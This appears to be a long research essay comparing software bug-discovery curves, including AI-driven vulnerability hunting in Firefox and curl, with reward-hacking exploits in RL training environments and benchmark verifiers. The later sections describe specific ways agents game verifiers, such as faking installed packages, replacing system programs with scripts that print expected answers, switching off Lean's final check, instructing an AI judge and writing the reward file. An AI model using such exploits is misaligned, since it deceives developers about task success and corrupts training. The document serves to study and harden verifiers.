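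Comparing old and new code within the same period is more reliable than using raw counts. If people search old and new code equally, a change in their overall effort doesn't change each group's share of the vulnerabilities found. In OpenBSD, the share of fixed vulnerabilities that came from version 2.3 fell from 75 percent in the first seven releases to 48 percent in the last seven. A general loss of interest in OpenBSD could not have caused that fall, although a shift of attention towards new features could have. Vulnerability lifetimes are also less sensitive to effort than counts are, though a new tool that uncovers many very old vulnerabilities will temporarily raise the average lifetime.

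Developers of training environments can measure effort much better than these researchers could, because they can log every attempt, the computation it used and the model that made it. The log shows how much a model searched but not how skillfully, because a thousand attempts late in training may cover possibilities that the same model could not have reached at the start.

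## What a better search does to the discovery curve

A fault's discovery rate depends on the program and on how people use it. Reliability engineers describe this use with an operational profile, which lists the program's operations and how often each one occurs. Suppose changes of address make up 1 percent of the requests to a bank's program, and a fault makes one in 100 of those changes fail. The fault then causes one failure in every 10,000 requests. If a postcode reform raises address changes to 20 percent of requests and the code stays the same, the fault causes one failure in every 500.

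The rates in a growth model therefore apply to one particular profile, and the model's forecast holds only while that profile lasts. This is why engineers try to test a program the way they expect customers to use it. People who search for vulnerabilities also have a profile, made up of the parts of the program they examine and the methods they use. This profile changes whenever they learn a technique or get a better tool, and an agent's profile changes throughout its training.

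### How a flat curve can start again

In the earlier program with 10 common faults and 100 rare ones, 100 hours of testing left about 99 rare faults and a failure intensity of 0.0099 per hour. If the testers then get a tool that finds each rare fault 100 times as fast, at 0.01 per hour instead of 0.0001, the 99 remaining faults together produce 0.99 discoveries per hour, close to the starting intensity of 1.01. In the next 100 hours the testers find about 63 faults, where the old method would have found one.

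The new curve also flattens. After 500 hours with the tool, fewer than one of the rare faults remains on average. If the program has no other faults, it is now nearly free of faults. But suppose it also contains 1,000 faults, each of which even the new tool has only a one-in-a-million chance of finding per hour. The testers would probably not have found any of them in those 500 hours, and the curve would look the same.

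Running more of the same search has a much weaker effect. *Fuzzing* (Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk, 2020) reports experiments on almost 300 open-source programs using fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding linearly more new bugs in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines.

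If fault rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the Musa–Okumoto pattern, each doubling of the search adds the same number of discoveries. That number is k ln 2, where k is the number of faults per unit of the natural log of the rate, so it is about seven if k is 10. A fuzzing team will eventually stop adding machines because finding the next bug costs too much, and its discoveries will level off with many faults still in the program. A tool that works differently can find some of those faults with much less searching.

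### Searchers who learn

Searchers can also improve without a new tool. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 widely used programs and measured the time from each release to the disclosure of its first vulnerability, and from that disclosure to the second. If each fault's discovery rate were constant and repairs were perfect, the first wait would be longer than the second slightly less than half the time, because there are more faults to find at the start. The first wait was longer in 431 releases (62 percent). The median release went 110 days before its first vulnerability was disclosed, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

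Clark and colleagues call this early quiet a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software. They found that 77 percent of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions. Searchers had already missed these faults in at least one release, so the faults were neither new nor easy to find. After a first discovery, searchers may know better where to look, have tools they can reuse, or be joined by others.

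The evidence is weaker than a sample of 700 releases would suggest. One vulnerability in shared code can be the first for several releases, so the releases aren't independent. Researchers also sometimes publish related vulnerabilities together, which shortens the wait for the second vulnerability even if nobody has learned anything. The 77 percent figure could partly reflect how much of a typical release is old code. Still, the result fits the S-shaped models better than the exponential one.

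### Firefox in 2026

The Firefox web browser provides a much larger example of a search improving. Its developers at Mozilla had been fuzzing it for years, and the density of vulnerabilities in its inherited code had mostly been falling. In 2025 they fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month, 258 in all. Then the AI company Anthropic scanned the browser with its model Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 more, which the developers fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026.

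Mozilla's April releases fixed 423 security bugs. Its releases in the previous fifteen months fixed 420 combined, based on monthly figures that the programmer Simon Willison transcribed from Mozilla's chart.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the April total. Besides the 271 bugs credited to Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla's staff found 111. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models, and a third from techniques such as fuzzing. Without Mythos Preview, the total would have been about 115, still more than five times the monthly average for 2025.

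Many of these bugs seem to have been like the rare faults in the example. Mozilla published details of twelve, including one that was 15 years old and one that was 20. Another was triggered only by a table with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years. The twelve were hand-picked, so we can't infer the typical age of the 423 from them, but the jump is far too large to be explained by new code.

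It is harder to tell how much of the rise from 22 to 271 came from the model itself. Between the two scans, Mozilla built a system that directs a model to a specific file, asks it to find a bug there, and has it run test cases to confirm what it finds. Mozilla credits the results to both better models and better ways of using them, but gives no figures for computing time. The rise therefore reflects both a better searcher and an unknown increase in effort.

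Comparable monthly totals since April do not seem to be public. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report only that many recent releases have included more security fixes. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 of them (65 percent) as high severity, almost the same share as among April's 271 bugs.

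This number is hard to compare with earlier ones because Mozilla has changed how it assigns CVEs, the standard identifiers for public vulnerabilities. It used to publish many internally found memory bugs under a single CVE, and Firefox 150 had 316 bugs under three of them. It now publishes each bug separately, so the CVE count would rise even if the number of bugs fell. Counted as bugs, 167 is about half of the 316, which may mean that the backlog is shrinking. But Mozilla also shortened its release cycle in September, so each release covers less time, and 167 in one release is still nearly eight times the monthly average for 2025.

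In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new security model had found 81 more vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla rated high severity. By then, Mozilla had been scanning the browser with AI models for months. The earlier models may have missed these vulnerabilities, they may not have been run on the right files, or developers may have added the faulty code since. Knowing the code's age would help distinguish these explanations.

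Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, like Mozilla, were fixing near-record numbers of security bugs or releasing patches more often.

### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

Mozilla concluded from its results in April that "the defects are finite" and that developers were becoming able to find every one.

The first half is in one sense trivial, since a program of finite length can have only finitely many distinct defects. The second half matters more, and Mozilla gives two reasons for it. Its engineers had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos Preview could not. They also hadn't seen the model find any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla infers that future models will not uncover whole new kinds of vulnerability, because Firefox is "complex,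 but not arbitrarily complex", having been built in modules so that people could reason about it.

Mozilla also argues that cheap discovery helps defenders more than attackers. Previously, an attacker could put months of expert work into finding a single bug, while defenders had to cover the whole browser. In the example program, if defenders searched for 1,000 hours with the old methods, an attacker would still have a 60 percent chance of finding a rare fault in the next 100 hours. If both had the tool that works 100 times as fast, the attacker's chance would fall to about 0.3 percent. This assumes that the defenders search first and that no further group of faults is reachable only with the next tool.

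There is little evidence for that last assumption. A model that can find every *category* of bug may still miss some bugs in each category. People can usually understand a bug once someone else has found it, so the fact that all known bugs are comprehensible is weak evidence about the hidden ones. Two weeks after making the claim, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs and that its scans still focused on selected files and functions.

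Mozilla warns in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the complexity of bugs could then grow as fast as the ability to find them, or faster. It considers it essential to keep critical software comprehensible to humans. The claim therefore applies to programs that people can understand, and it depends on developers keeping them that way.

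### Two tests on curl

In *Approaching zero bugs?*, written in late April 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, suggests two ways to check whether a project is running out of bugs. If tools can find nearly everything, the vulnerabilities they report should soon be only ones introduced recently, so the age of vulnerabilities when found should fall towards zero. The rate of bug fixes should also drop, because there would be less to fix.

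Neither had started to fall. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, while warning that one project is weak statistical evidence.

The two tests are not equally good. The earlier program gains two faults a week and has settled at 100. Suppose a new tool raises the weekly rate at which testers find each fault from 0.02 to 0.2. Discoveries jump from two a week to 20, then fall back to two as the number of faults settles at ten. The long-run rate of fixes is the same as before, although the program has a tenth as many faults. The average age of the faults found falls slowly, from 50 weeks when the tool arrives to 38 after ten weeks and 15 after twenty, and eventually reaches five. If the tool is especially good at finding old, rare faults, the average may rise first.

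Age is therefore the better indicator, but Stenberg's graph would be slow to show a change. It plots the average and median age of all the vulnerabilities ever found in curl, which numbered 188 by the end of April. Ten new ones with an age of zero would lower that average by only about 5 percent. A graph that treated each year's finds separately would show a change much sooner.

The later releases don't suggest that curl was running out of vulnerabilities either. Stenberg's release notes give the figures for the first three rows below, from April, June and September. For October, the number of fixes comes from Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) and the number of vulnerabilities from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 16 October (2026).

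| Release in 2026 | Days since previous release | Fixes | Fixes per day | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April | 49 | 282 | 5.8 | 8 | 1.1 |
| June | 56 | 276 | 4.9 | 18 | 2.3 |
| September | 70 | 302 | 4.3 | 9 | 0.9 |
| October | 42 | 216 | 5.1 | 24 | 4.0 |

The curl developers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest, so the September figures were poor evidence that the wave was over. On 7 October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the next release would come early because one of the 22 was serious. The number had grown to 24 by the release, and two days later the team had confirmed another five. In April, Stenberg had guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but these four releases alone contained 59.

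People were also searching more. In April, curl received reports at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. About 15 or 16 percent of the reports were real vulnerabilities, at or above the 2024 share. If curl had nearly run out of vulnerabilities, that share would probably have fallen as reports increased, though better tools could have hidden the decline by raising the quality of the reports.

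### When a search comes back empty

Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, disputes that developers could know when they had found every bug. He cites another security researcher, Halvar Flake, who compared hunting for bugs to fishing in a murky lake. When the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or you may need a different rod or a net. Developers can rarely test every state a program might enter. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, but it establishes only the properties someone thought to specify, and its assumptions may be false.

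Something similar happened with curl. In May, Mythos's first scan found a single low-severity problem. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, thought decades of careful work on curl explained the result, but added that it did not mean curl was free of bugs. The June release then set a record with 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reported six of them, and says they included the oldest security issue ever reported in curl (AISLE, 2026). The serious flaw that forced the early October release affected every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so it was already in the code when Mythos scanned it.

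Saxe's other objection is that some bugs depend on intentions that nobody has written down. Suppose a hospital's rule is that only doctors who are American citizens may see patients' records, but its program also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. If the rule appears nowhere in the code, a model can't identify the bug from the code alone. Someone may even have to decide what the rule should be. Memory errors, by contrast, are wrong whatever the program is for, and Saxe expects cheap AI to find and fix them with little human help.

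This narrows the disagreement with Mozilla considerably. Mozilla's system confirms a bug by running a test that reproduces it, and its engineers rate most serious bugs by recognisable signs of memory corruption. Its evidence is therefore strongest for the kind of bug that Saxe also considers easy. One exception among the twelve published bugs let a compromised web page's process pass an image to the browser's more privileged main process. Finding it required judging which inputs the browser should trust. The model could infer the intended design, probably because the separation between the two processes is a basic part of Firefox.

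Verifiers for reinforcement learning look more like the hospital's program. You can recognise a memory error without knowing what the program is for, but a solution counts as an exploit only because it fails to do what the developers intended, and their tests may capture that intention poorly.

Later searches could strengthen either side. Mozilla's claim would gain support if a stronger model searched all of Firefox, with at least as much computing as the previous one, and found few vulnerabilities, nearly all in recent code. It would gain more if several successive models did the same. Saxe's first objection would gain support if each new model found old vulnerabilities in files that earlier models had searched. His second would gain support if people kept finding violations of unwritten rules after the automated searches had stopped finding vulnerabilities.

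So far, curl fits Saxe's first objection better, because a search in May found almost nothing and missed a serious flaw. The 81 vulnerabilities found in Firefox in November show that the earlier searches had not found everything, but they don't contradict the claim that a later search could. Mozilla could make the record much more informative by publishing when each vulnerability entered the code and which models had already searched the affected file.

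## Whether the exploits of an environment form a finite set

The exploits of a training environment, like the defects of a program, are finite in a trivial sense. Suppose an agent can write at most 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per attempt and chooses each from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible attempts then has about 4,700 digits, so only finitely many attempts can earn reward without doing the task. But blocking one of them would be useless, because the agent could rename a variable and still earn the reward.

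So the first premise of the patching argument is true in a sense that doesn't help developers. They need a set of exploits small enough to work through, and to get one they must group attempts that cheat in the same way. The number of exploits then depends on how they group the attempts.

### What counts as one exploit

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must set up a virtual display so that a server can take browser screenshots at three screen sizes. Models found three independent ways to pass without a working display. One was to build empty software packages with the required names, so that the system listed them as installed. Another was to start a dummy process that looked like the display server. The third was to replace the program that reports the available screen sizes with a script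 that printed the three expected answers. Checking that the reporting program is genuine would stop the third exploit but not the other two.

This task has at least three exploits if each mechanism counts as one, but it may have only one if exploits are counted by design flaw. The flaw is that the verifier relies on reports from software the agent controls. A verifier that used its own tools to display and capture a test image at each size would probably defeat all three fakes.

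A redesign can remove many exploits at once, whereas the patching argument assumes that each patch removes one. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved the verifiers of 102 terminal tasks into separate sandboxes that received only the agent's output files. This cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9 to 30.1 percent before they patched any particular exploit. Android's change of programming language similarly removed a whole class of faults.

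Even closely related research teams count exploits in different units. Zhong and colleagues use "exploit" for a single successful hack, while Zeng and colleagues use it for the mechanism. Their counts of exploitable environments also differ. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) includes 3,632 recorded hacks from 331 tasks. Zhong and colleagues report the same number of hacks in 323 environments, and Zeng and colleagues in 409. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used collection of 89 tasks, the count of exploitable environments rose from 13 in June to 47 in October. Since the total number of hacks didn't change, the difference probably comes from how the researchers grouped or classified them.

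Whether a discovery curve flattens can also depend on the unit counted. Bercovich and colleagues sorted the hacks into 11 overlapping categories, such as fabricating the expected output or replacing system programs. The rarest category contains 38 of the 3,632 hacks. A random sample of 300 would include every category about 95 percent of the time, so a developer who counted categories would usually see discoveries stop after less than a tenth of the data, but could go on finding new exploitable tasks long afterwards. Broad categories make convergence look easy, particularly if someone draws them up after seeing all the hacks.

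### Bugs, exploits and intentions

Some exploits are ordinary bugs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a memory error in the reward code, which the agent can use to set its own score. It distinguishes such bugs from solutions that are literally valid but don't meet the designer's intent, such as a cleaning robot closing its eyes so it sees no mess.

The robot's case supports an argument that exploits are not like bugs. A bug is a departure from a specification, so two engineers with the same specification should be able to agree on whether a program has one. An exploit can satisfy everything the developers wrote down but violate what they meant. Bercovich and colleagues put 849 of their hacks, or 23 percent, in this category. The loopholes in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* also comply with the written rules. The paper measures a loophole's depth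 by the number of independent patches needed to close it.

The set of exploits may not be fixed in advance, because the developers may not have decided what they want. Suppose they reward an agent for making a program start faster, and the agent postpones half the loading until the user first clicks a button. Some developers would call this a sensible improvement and others would call it cheating. A developer who had never considered the possibility would have to decide which it was after seeing it.

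Software specifications are also incomplete, as in Saxe's hospital example, which makes the contrast between exploits and bugs less sharp. Most recorded hacks are also clear cases rather than borderline ones. For example, a script that prints three lines of text is clearly not what someone who asks for a virtual display wants.

A reference solution only approximates what the developers intended. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 code patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding model. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the official fix on at least one input described in the bug report. A model reviewing the 169 judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 but judged another 32 to be wrong. Wrong patches therefore made up 6.4 percent of the 873 if both models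 had to agree, and 10.5 percent if either was enough. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the official fix did.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A related argument is that each patch tends to push the agent towards a close variant of what the patch blocked. The original version is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that covered AI alignment. It describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, so they penalise every drug on a list. It then considers inventing a drug that isn't on the list, building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying humans to do it, and running an advertising campaign for heroin.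 After each patch the AI behaves well until its options expand again.

Suppose the best available plan under an AI's preferences Uᵢ is Xᵢ, which people find unacceptable. They add a penalty Pᵢ to exclude it, which gives new preferences Uᵢ₊₁. When more options become available, the best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ is Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ just enough to avoid the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect this. The forbidden behaviour probably scored highly on the original reward, and a patch that only forbids it does not remove the reasons for the high score.

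The argument requires only that the agent becomes able to use another exploit each time it improves, not that there are infinitely many. In the Goel–Okumoto model, this would mean that the total *a* rises during training.

Arbital states three preconditions. The agent must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that blocking one route leads it to others. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant variants. The designers must lack an exact definition of what they value in that domain. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since anyone can check that no other square works almost like the centre. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but it fails the third condition because its rules define exactly what counts as winning.

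These exceptions support the main reply to the argument, which is that a narrow task with a checkable result leaves little room for neighbouring strategies. Suppose an agent must sort a list, and the verifier draws a new random list each time and compares the agent's output with the correct order. If the agent can affect only its output, it has to sort the list or make an extremely lucky guess, so a forbidden shortcut has no close variant that works.

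In the comments on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximising a goal while ruling out some bad solutions with improvised penalties looks hopeless, but he expects reasonable designers to avoid that approach. This is less reassuring for training environments, since developers do patch verifiers one exploit at a time.

Rajan's results partly support the narrow-task reply. An attacking agent had up to an hour on each task in Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks require results such as fitted parameters, reconstructed maps and proofs. It passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. However, its instructions forbade reading the tests or tampering with the grading, so the trial mostly tested for weaknesses in how the verifiers judged results.

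Rajan also took correct outputs for 40 of these tasks and corrupted them in known ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward when the other important values were missing. The attacking agent had finished four of those five tasks without finding the weakness, so its failure to find a weakness doesn't show that a verifier is sound.

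A narrow task can also run in a complex computing environment. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest results to check, but in another benchmark a model got a false proof past the proof-checking language Lean by writing a command that switched off the final check. *CUDA-L1* described a similar problem with fast numerical programs, where the correct result was easy to define but the model could still manipulate the timing. The reply is therefore strongest when the agent can't affect anything except the answer it submits.

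### When two reward functions can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a theorem that might seem to rule out a verifier with no exploits. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is what the agent receives. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value J is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

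J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy reward and J₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ increases the agent's proxy reward but gives the designers less of what they want.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers the latter. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable. This proxy omits the kitchen, but it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

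That safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns an average proxy reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen earns no proxy reward but is worth 1 to the owner.

The theorem generalises this example. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, and over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so policies of equal value lie on a plane, and the planes for different values are parallel. If the planes for two reward functions tilt differently, some change of policy raises one value and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only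 those that are almost deterministic, are considered.

The result is more favourable for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that an unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor identical in ranking to the true reward. One way to construct it is to change the true reward gradually and stop when two policies that were ranked differently first have equal value. At that point, the proxy no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it has not reversed the order of any pair. If all stochastic policies were available, some other pair would already have been reversed.

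*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement. The policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, if the true reward ranks one above the other, any non-constant proxy must either rank them the same way or reverse the order.

Language models normally sample their words at random, so the result for stochastic policies applies to them. But it concerns only whether a conflict exists, not how many exploits there are or how easily an agent would find them. Suppose a verifier rewards every correct repair and also one absurd program that no model would ever write. The pair is hackable, because a policy that always writes that program scores higher than one that produces a correct repair half the time. A verifier with a thousand common exploits is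 also hackable, and patching 999 of them would greatly improve it but leave it hackable.

Counting the conflicting pairs of policies wouldn't show how many weaknesses the verifier has either, because if one pair conflicts, tiny changes to the policies' probabilities give infinitely many more.

The theorem counts against the strictest meaning of convergence, in which no exploits remain. For nearly any fixed list of tests, there is a program that stores the expected answers and fails on other inputs, even if the agent has almost no chance of guessing those answers. The theorem still allows the attack success rate to become very small. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

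### BenchJack and the difference between a flaw and a design

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how far patching can go in practice. It introduces BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark for flaws and write a working exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

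They applied it to ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in areas such as coding, web browsing and desktop use. On nine of them, the exploits achieved nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, which Wang and colleagues sorted into eight classes:

| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and evaluator not isolated | A file left by the agent loads with the tests and marks them all as passed |
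| Answers within reach | A public repository contains the questions with their answers |
| Evaluator runs the agent's input as code | A submitted answer replaces the function that compares answers |
| AI judge open to instructions | The agent's answer tells the judge to mark it correct |
| Weak text matching | One answer lists every number from 0 to 999, plus "yes" and "no" |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A submission that crashes the scorer does not count as a failure |
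| Trust in output the agent can alter | The agent writes the reward file before the evaluator runs |
| Excessive permissions | The agent can control the machine that hosts its sandbox |

The total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how exploitable the benchmarks were, because most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Removing 50 single-task flaws might hardly change the attack success rate, because one flaw shared by all the tasks could keep it near 100 percent. Isolation failures were relatively few but tended to affect every task.

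Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent patch each benchmark once. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the new exploits worked on many tasks. A developer who tested the patches only against the old exploits would have thought them successful.

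They attribute the difference to design. Patches were easy to get around when the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, for instance by running in the same process. They call such flaws "design choices to be undone" and argue that patching the code cannot undo them. The four benchmarks that improved generally had better isolation and handled the agent's output more strictly. This explanation is plausible, although SWE-bench Pro was one of the four, and Wang and colleagues had listed poor isolation as one of its major flaws.

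They continued with those four benchmarks (AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena and OSWorld) for three rounds of patching and renewed attack. The share of exploitable tasks fell each round, ending below 10 percent on all four and at zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

This is good evidence that patching can remove every exploit that one searcher can find. It is weaker evidence about patching in general, because Wang and colleagues picked the four benchmarks that had responded best to the first round. The same tool, BenchJack, also guided the patches and measured their success, so a count of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits.

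### Errors in counting exploits

A searcher's reports of success can also be wrong. The first version of Rajan's audit, in June 2026, reported that 14 of 49 coding tasks (28.6 percent) from SWE-bench Verified accepted an incorrect patch. For the revised version in November, Rajan compared the passing patches with the official fixes and found that on three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only by reproducing the official fix. The corrected figure was 11 tasks (22.4 percent).

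The error was larger when the attacker couldn't see any of the official fix. In that setting, 28 of the 91 passing "exploits" by Claude Sonnet 5.5 (31 percent) were the official fix with trivial differences in the code. When the prompt included the first 30 lines of the official fix and told the model to avoid that solution, only 6 of 141 (4 percent) were. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one, though the model may also have remembered some fixes from its training data. Patching these "exploits" would make the verifier reject correct work.

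It is also easy to undercount exploits. Given the same prompt as the original attacker, the stronger Sonnet 5.5 found incorrect patches for 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of three runs, an average of 57.8 percent, and for 35 tasks across all three. A patch counted as incorrect if it behaved differently from the official fix on any input, so these figures include some harmless differences. The average was 21.8 percent when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report described.

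Repairs can also distort the count. Rajan had a model write tests to block the exploits, and 61.9 percent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the official fix. In one run that did not check for this, an AI judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of the repairs.

Careful human repair also leaves exploits behind. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and confirmed exploits on 23. One exploit passed off a table of the 16 queries in the tests as a query rewriter. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan's checks didn't establish whether it was correct, so this attacker exploited between 23 and 58 tasks.

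## Experiments that attack and repair a verifier in rounds

Careful human repair still left exploits in SWE-bench Pro. An obvious response is to attack the verifier again after every patch, which takes people a lot of work but models much less. Two related teams automated this in 2026, Zhong and colleagues in June and Zeng and colleagues in October. Both measured attack success before and after repeated repair, so their results are the closest available equivalent to a failure record for a verifier.

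### The hacker-fixer loop

Both teams used a loop with three roles, each filled by a model in its own sandbox. In Zhong and colleagues' version, a round goes as follows:

1. A hacker receives the task and tries to earn the reward without doing it. It has three attempts, and after a failure it can read a summary of what went wrong.
2. A fixer receives a record of the successful exploit and edits the verifier or the environment to block it.
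3. A solver attempts the task honestly against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.

In the next round, the hacker attacks the patched version. The loop ends when the hacker fails all its attempts or the loop reaches its round limit. The loop includes a solver because the easiest way to block every exploit is to reject every submission.

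In the main experiments, the hacker could read the verifier's code, which an agent in training normally can't. This access was meant to help a cheap model find weaknesses that a stronger model might find without it. The researchers then tested the patched verifiers with stronger models that hadn't been used in the loop. In an unhinted attack, the model is told only the task and that it should cheat. In a hinted attack, it also receives descriptions of known exploits. Only Zeng and colleagues tested with a verifier-aware attack, in which the model reads the patched verifier's code.

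The conditions in these experiments favour the patching argument, and a real training run does not guarantee any of them. Each exploit is patched as soon as it is found, the solver checks each patch, and the same model searches for exploits in every round.

### KernelBench: no successful attacks, but no end of exploits

KernelBench is a collection of tasks in which a model writes a program for a graphics processor. The reward is the program's speedup over a reference program. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 100 tasks, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. The tasks use the same verifier code, so the fixers could copy one another's patches from a shared store. By the end, the first task's verifier contained patches from 13 other tasks and none of its own.

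They tested that one verifier with 133 hinted and 49 unhinted attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that succeeded and the percentage of the same model's honest solutions that passed. The right-hand columns show results for the verifier as the loop left it, and the left-hand columns show results after the researchers relaxed two over-strict checks.

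| Round | Hinted, relaxed | Unhinted, relaxed | Honest, relaxed | Hinted, as left | Unhinted, as left | Honest, as left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 62 | 76 | 98 | | | |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 98 | | | |
| 5 | 41 | 61 | 98 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the left-hand columns, patching seems to make the verifier worse between rounds 2 and 5. The right-hand columns show that the loop's own version at round 5 blocked nearly every attack but also rejected every honest solution. Relaxing the strict checks probably let back in some attacks that nothing else was stopping. By round 8, the other patches were enough without the strict checks.

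The strict checks survived because, to save time, the researchers used a fixed reference solution as the solver on KernelBench. That solution never used the standard method for loading custom code, so it still passed after a patch blocked that method. In round 11, a fixer tested its work on a solution that did use the method, noticed the failure and narrowed the check. In the next two rounds, fixers copied the broad check back from the shared store, and honest solutions failed again. Software makers have the same problem when a later change undoes a correct security patch.

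With the checks relaxed, the attack success rate did converge to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also reached zero by round 8 for Claude Opus 4.7, which had started at 44 percent with hints and 61 percent without. Both models were stronger than the one in the loop, so this is also some evidence for convergence in the sense that includes stronger models. However, the researchers collected the attacks once and rescored the same programs after each round. They argue that this is fair because a model that can't see the verifier and gets no feedback would submit the same programs each time. But an agent in training gets feedback through the reward and can change its approach when an exploit stops working.

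The hacker in the loop was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, so the total had not leveled off. Some were of a kind that the public reports behind the hints did not cover. In one, the hacker slowed the reference program instead of speeding up its own, which none of the 49 unhinted attacks had tried. A developer who watched only the success rate would have stopped patching at round 8, whereas waiting for discoveries to stop would have meant patching beyond round 14.

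The result was the opposite in a version of the experiment with a weaker search, where the hacker couldn't read the verifier and the fixers couldn't share patches. The hacker stopped finding exploits after two rounds, but only because it was weak. Against the patched verifier, 52 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's hinted attacks and 20 percent of its unhinted ones still worked, and Opus 4.7 succeeded exactly as often as it had before any patching.

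### Terminal Bench: partial success and tasks that nobody can check

Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which involve varied work on a command line. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded 39 percent of the time before the loop and 17 percent after it. The share of tasks where at least one of three such attacks succeeded fell from 56 to 30 percent. This improvement is large, but the results are still far from the zero on KernelBench.

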